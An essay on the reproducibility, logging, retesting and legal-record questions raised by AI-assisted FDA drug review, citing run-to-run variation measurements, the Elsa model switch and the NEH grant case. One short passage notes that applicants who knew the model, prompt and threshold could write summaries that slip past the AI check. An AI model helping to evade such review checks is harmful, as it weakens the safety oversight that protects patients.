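In October 2026 Suzuki measured how often commercial models change their answers when given the same prompt repeatedly. He tested seven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each through two routes (usually the developer's own service and a cloud company's), making 14 deployments. Each of the 70 prompts combined public FDA documents on blood glucose meters with one requirement. The model had to answer "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine" and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent every prompt five times a day on two consecutive days, requesting the least random settings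 each deployment would accept.

Twelve of the 14 deployments gave different verdicts when at least one prompt was repeated. Ten did so within a single day, and the other two only between days. For example, one requirement was that a study include at least two meters, with at least ten measurements on each at every glucose level. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 returned "satisfied" once, "not satisfied" once and "cannot determine" three times. The "satisfied" and "not satisfied" answers cited different studies in the same document.

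The table shows, for some of the deployments, how many of the 70 prompts produced a change within one day.

| Model and route | Verdict changed | Cited passages changed | Any text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 through Amazon | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash through Google's Gemini service | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI | 6 | 11 | 70 |
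| Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna through Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Suzuki's own system | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 12 of the 14 deployments, the cited passages changed on more prompts than the verdict did. Reviewers read those passages to check an AI's answer, so two reviewers could approve the same verdict after checking different evidence. The two rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 show that recording only the model's name doesn't identify the system the agency tested. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts all day and then changed one or two the next day, which a one-day test would have missed.

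Some of this variation comes from deliberate randomness in how software picks the next word. Most of the deployments rejected or ignored the setting that turns it off. But a model's answers can vary even without this randomness, because computers round the result of each addition, and the order of the additions affects the last digits. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the grouping can change that order. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference decides which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word. Suzuki could observe the commercial services only from outside, so he could not tell which cause produced the variation in each.

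Suzuki also built a system in which the grouping of requests did not affect the results. It ran a model with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 31B, on his own hardware. The 776 assessments it produced from 337 documents were identical when he restarted the system, reordered the files, waited a day or moved to another machine with the same kind of graphics processor. On a different kind of processor, 34 of the 776 verdicts changed. Suzuki's company built the system, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the result.

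The experiment measured repeatability, but nobody checked whether the 776 assessments were correct, and a system can repeat the same mistake every time.

### Exact repetition or a known rate of variation

The effects of changing a system are much easier to see if it gives exactly the same output each time it runs on the same file. Suppose an agency replaces its model, reruns 1,000 stored files and finds that 60 verdicts have changed. If rerunning the old model would have changed 50, the new model may account for only a few of the 60, and nobody can tell which. With a system that repeats itself exactly, the new model caused all 60 changes, and reviewers know which files to reopen. An auditor can also regenerate an old report and confirm that it matches the stored copy.

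Requiring identical results would narrow an agency's choice of AI. The agency would have to host the model itself, which for now means using one with downloadable weights, and keep the same kind of processor for as long as it wanted identical results. In Suzuki's test, the setting that made concurrent requests repeatable also lengthened the run by 18 percent. These drawbacks may be acceptable, but an agency that gave up an AI with a 6 percent miss rate for one with a 12 percent rate, because the second always gives the same results, would make its records easier to reproduce while putting patients at greater risk.

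Variation between runs can also be useful. Suppose the hypothetical safety check detects a certain omission in 80 percent of runs. Five independent runs would all miss it only about once in 3,000 attempts. If the runs disagree, the reviewer also learns that the case is close, which couldn't happen with a system that always gives the same answer. But extra runs raise more false alarms, and they can't find an omission that the AI always misses.

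For most regulatory work, it is enough for the agency to know how often the system's output changes between runs and to store the output it relied on. The agency should measure this rate over several days, for both the verdict and the cited evidence. A handful of runs are too few, because five identical answers rule out only a chance of change above 45 percent per run. Identical output on every run is worth requiring for a narrow check that nobody redoes, if a model the agency can host does the check well enough.

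Suzuki found no regulation that requires identical output. The closest is a consultation draft of EU rules for medicine manufacturing, which would keep language models out of critical uses because their output varies. Its drafters have since discussed allowing them in those uses.

### The change of model behind Elsa

An agency may have to replace its AI at short notice for reasons unrelated to the AI's performance. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, during a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over the models' military uses (Chew and Yang, 2026, *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*). Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, originally ran on Anthropic's Claude. Within days of the order, the health department cut off employees' direct access to Claude, a spokesperson confirmed to Fierce Biotech (*HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump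 seeks full government blacklisting*).

Claude remained available inside Elsa at first. But a banner on an internal FDA website announced that Google's Gemini "will become the primary model going forward", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. Before the switch, one FDA employee told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and predicted that changing models would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

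A federal court paused the president's order on 26 March, and the GSA, which runs shared purchasing for the government, restored Anthropic's models to its own services. The GSA's statement doesn't mention Elsa. Wagner, in *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*, written after Elsa 4.0 was released in May, says the March change of model took place.

Chew and Yang (2026) say in *Elsa's AI Model Migration* that the consulting firm Deloitte had built Elsa's search software and prompt templates around Claude. They argue that the FDA therefore had to retest the whole system, and they found little public information about how it would do so. The FDA may have run good tests without announcing them. However, Suzuki found that even the same model can behave differently through another provider, so it is hard to assume that a new model will behave like the old one.

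How much to retest depends on what changed.

| What changed | What the agency should test again |
|---|---|
| The model | The AI's miss rate on seeded files, whether reviewers catch its misses, and its work in a short shadow trial |
| The search software | Whether it finds the right passages, and then the AI's miss rate |
| The prompt | The AI's miss rate and false alarms on seeded files |
| The provider or hardware | Repeated runs over several days, and a sample of the seeded files |
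| The format of submissions | Whether the software extracts the text and data correctly |

A better average score doesn't make the new model safe to substitute without this work, because it may miss deaths that the old model would have found. Reviewers also need time to learn where the new model tends to fail.

An agency could not complete these tests in the few days it might have after a political order or a supplier's bankruptcy. It could test a second model in advance and keep it ready. Otherwise, reviewers should resume doing the safety check themselves until the replacement has passed.

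### What to log

The log for the safety check should let someone who was not there work out what happened.

| What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, provider and settings | Whether this was the system that the agency had tested |
| The full prompt, including instructions that the software added | What the agency asked the AI to do |
| The files the AI could search, with their versions | Whether it had the final dataset |
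| The passages it retrieved | Whether it missed a death because the search failed |
| Every output, including reruns | Whether someone repeated the check until the answer suited them |
| The reviewer's edits, with a name, date and reason | What a person accepted, changed or rejected |

Keeping only the prompt would not be enough. *Prompt Governance* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on the standing instructions that developers and software companies give to language models, and found disagreement about whether such instructions reliably make a model behave as intended. Most developers also keep their own instructions confidential and can change them quickly. The agency's contract should require the developer to announce such changes so that the log can at least record their dates.

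The agency should keep its own copies of all this material. Providers differ in how long they store prompts, and Chew and Yang warn that the settings may not carry over to a new model. The agency will also have stored outputs that it can no longer reproduce. EU law requires companies to keep a medical device's technical documents for at least ten years, and Suzuki points out that this is far longer than a commercial model is likely to remain available.

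A hash is a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Changing even one letter produces a different hash, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the stored file. Suzuki's system records a hash at every stage, so comparing the hashes from two runs also shows where they first diverged.

### The FDA's rules on files and appeals

An FDA rule, 21 CFR 10.70, already requires the agency to document every significant decision under the laws it administers. The employees who handle a matter must make sure its administrative file is complete. The file must document the basis for the decision, including relevant reviews, memoranda and consultants' opinions. It must also contain the recommendations of the individual employees responsible and show any significant differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them.

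A written document in the file must carry a date and its author's signature. Once it is complete, nobody may alter or remove it, and later revisions must go in a new document. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it fits an AI-assisted review reasonably well. The AI can't sign its report, so a reviewer has to sign a memorandum adopting some or all of it and attach the report. A chat window whose contents disappear after a month would not be an adequate place for the only copy.

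The rule also helps with a problem Chew and Yang raise. If the FDA reviewed an application partly with Claude and partly with Gemini, the file may contain conflicting analyses, which they think could expose the decision to legal challenge. Human reviewers also disagree, and under the rule, the file should show their disagreements. But the agency would have trouble defending its decision if the two analyses disagreed about an important harm and nobody explained which one it had accepted.

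Under a companion rule, 21 CFR 10.75, a company can ask an agency employee's supervisor to review the employee's decision, and the request can move up through the agency's normal channels. The review must rest on the information in the administrative file. If the company presents new information, the matter goes back to a lower level for reconsideration.

Suppose the safety check reports that a summary omits two cases of liver failure, and the FDA cites the omission when it declines to approve the drug. The company replies that the AI counted one patient twice under different code numbers and that the summary does report the other case. The supervisor could settle the point in an afternoon if the file included the patient codes and retrieved passages, but would have little to examine if it contained only the reviewer's statement that two cases are missing.

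Internal appeals matter more because a company usually can't challenge a complete response letter directly in court. In *Nostrum Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2022), a case about a generic drug, the D.C. Circuit held that such a letter was not a final decision it could review.

### What a court expects an agency to explain

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency has to examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its decision, and that it can't ignore an important part of the problem. The government had dropped a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, reasoning that manufacturers would mostly install detachable belts, which might save few lives. The Court held that the agency should have explained why it did not simply require airbags.

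Under *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery* (1943), an agency may defend a decision in court only with the reasons it gave when it made the decision. The Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganizing. The Supreme Court found that the legal principles the Commission had cited did not support the refusal, and it would not consider the other grounds that the Commission's lawyers offered. The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result for better reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. A company that wins on this ground may therefore gain only a new decision, which can still be a refusal.

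Together, these rulings would protect an agency that used AI carefully. A court examines the agency's reasons, so it doesn't matter that an AI's stated reasoning may differ from what produced its answer, as long as an official adopted reasons that the evidence supports. But if the FDA refused a drug because of an AI's faulty analysis, it could not defend the refusal with a stronger analysis that a newer model wrote after the company sued.

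*State Farm* also bears on delegation because, if nobody repeated the safety check, the finding that the summary is complete rests partly on the AI's reliability. A court could reasonably ask why the agency trusted the AI. Saying that the reviewer read its report would be a poor answer if the agency had never measured how often the AI or the reviewer missed something.

### The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT's help

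No court appears to have ruled yet on a drug review that used a language model. The most detailed ruling on another agency's use of a language model is Judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and public programmes. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of the agency's grants, worth over $100 million.

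Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting body, ran the process. One of them, Justin Fox, pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He told it to answer yes or no, with an explanation of less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI or give ChatGPT the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. Fox put its answers into the spreadsheets he used to choose which grants to cancel.

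The acting head of the agency did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. When he objected that some of the explanations made no sense, the DOGE employees overruled him.

The government first gave the court an administrative record of 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to complete the record with "all documents and materials directly or indirectly considered" by the decision-makers. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including those that revealed the use of ChatGPT. Without them, the court could not have told whether the official explanation was the real one.

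In May 2026 McMahon held the cancellations unlawful because they violated freedom of speech and equal protection and because DOGE had no legal power to make them. She did not rule on whether they were also arbitrary under *State Farm*. She rejected the government's suggestion that any discrimination came from ChatGPT, which she called "the Government's chosen instrument". She noted that the government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's answer and spared the grant.

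A drug review is very different because FDA reviewers have scientific training and legal authority, and they read much more than a one-paragraph description. The ruling also doesn't bind other judges. But its reasoning about the record would apply equally to a careful agency, because it depends on what the decision-makers considered, not on how badly they behaved. The ruling also suggests that an agency that claims to check its AI should be able to produce examples of people rejecting the AI's answers.

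### Which AI documents belong in the record

The broad test McMahon applied would put an AI's report in the record if a reviewer relied on it, even if the official who signed the decision never saw it. The main counterargument is that courts usually leave an agency's internal deliberations out of the record. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that deliberative documents are immaterial unless someone shows bad faith or improper behaviour, because a court judges the agency's stated reasons. An AI's draft might be treated like a staff draft and left out for the same reason.

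One reason to protect drafts is that employees will write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read them. That reason is weak for text a model generated, because a model has no career to protect, but it is stronger for the reviewer's prompts. A reviewer who asks the AI for the best argument against her own view is still forming her judgment, and she may stop asking if the company's lawyers will read the exchange.

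Whether a document belongs in the record should depend more on the role it played in the decision than on whether a person or a machine wrote it. The record should include any AI report that supplied a finding, the passages it relied on and the reviewer's corrections. If the AI replaced a person's check, the record should also include a summary of the test results that justified relying on it. The agency should keep abandoned drafts and exploratory questions separately, so that a judge who sees signs of bad faith can order their release.

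Keeping these records would not add much paper. A safety check of 20 organ systems might produce a ten-page report and 100 retrieved passages, for a submission of several hundred thousand pages. Not every mistake in those records would overturn a decision, because courts reviewing agencies disregard harmless errors. If the AI miscounted a headache but the agency refused approval because of liver failure, the company would still lose its challenge.

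### Telling applicants how the agency used AI

Applicants know their own data, so they are well placed to correct an AI's false alarms. In the example of the patient counted twice, the company could spot the error in minutes if the FDA told it which records the AI had matched. Without that information, the company might spend months answering the wrong question. Chew and Yang advise companies to ask the FDA which model is reviewing their submission and to request notice if the model changes during the review.

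The FDA's current position offers applicants little. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, officials said in 2026 that AI was not making regulatory decisions, though they would not rule this out in future. They also said the agency does not share Elsa's output with other entities or "stakeholders" without explicit statutory authority. Read literally, this would keep a company from seeing Elsa's output about its own drug.

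Confidentiality justifies some of this caution. FDA says Elsa's models do not train on company submissions, which should prevent a model from memorizing one company's secrets and repeating them to another. But a search can retrieve a confidential passage without any training. Officials have said HALO separates data by centre, but competing drug companies apply to the same centre. A full log could therefore contain a rival's manufacturing method. The agency can avoid disclosing it by giving each applicant only the passages from its own submission, and should investigate any log that contains another company's.

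The other objection is that companies will use what they learn to get past the AI. If they knew the model, the prompt and the threshold for reporting a problem, they could more easily write a summary that the AI would not flag. But keeping everything secret would not stop a determined company, which could practise on a similar commercial model.

The agency should tell a company about any adverse finding that came from an AI, with the evidence from its own files, while the company can still respond. After the decision, the agency should state which tasks the AI performed, which version it used and how often that version erred in testing. It can keep the prompts, thresholds and seeded files secret, because applicants don't need them and they would reveal the test. It doesn't have to report false alarms that reviewers dismissed, since these had no effect on the decision and reporting them would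 invite pointless disputes.

Even if the agency disclosed everything to applicants, this would mostly expose false alarms, since a company has no reason to point out problems the AI missed. To find those problems, the agency must conduct its own audits and let people outside the company read its reasons.

### Fewer published refusals

Outsiders may now see fewer of those reasons. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA appeared to stop publishing complete response letters, at least temporarily, in November 2026. The agency also shelved the priority voucher pilot, which eased one source of pressure on reviewers.

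The FDA had stopped releasing the letters in April after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company, then confirmed the pause in July and resumed publication days later, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. The petition asked for advance notice so that companies could contest what the agency blacked out. Eva Temkin, an industry lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert*, went further and argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations.

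Companies' announcements are a poor substitute for the letters themselves. Life Science Leader cites a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 of the letters with the press releases that followed. The press releases reflected only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons for not approving the drugs, or about 14 percent.

Outside scientists can check whether the studies cited in a published letter exist and whether its objections make sense, even though the letter may not reveal whether an AI contributed to it. They can also compare letters written before and after a change of model. The FDA still has to publish its reviews of new drugs it approves, so the pause mainly hides refusals. If an AI's false alarm keeps a useful drug off the market, the company may be the only outsider to see the reason.

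European law is more open on this point. The regulation on EU-wide authorisations requires public access to information about every refusal and the reasons for it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives people access to their own files, within limits that protect confidentiality and business secrets. Both were written before regulators had language models, and neither specifically requires the EMA to disclose the use of AI in an assessment.
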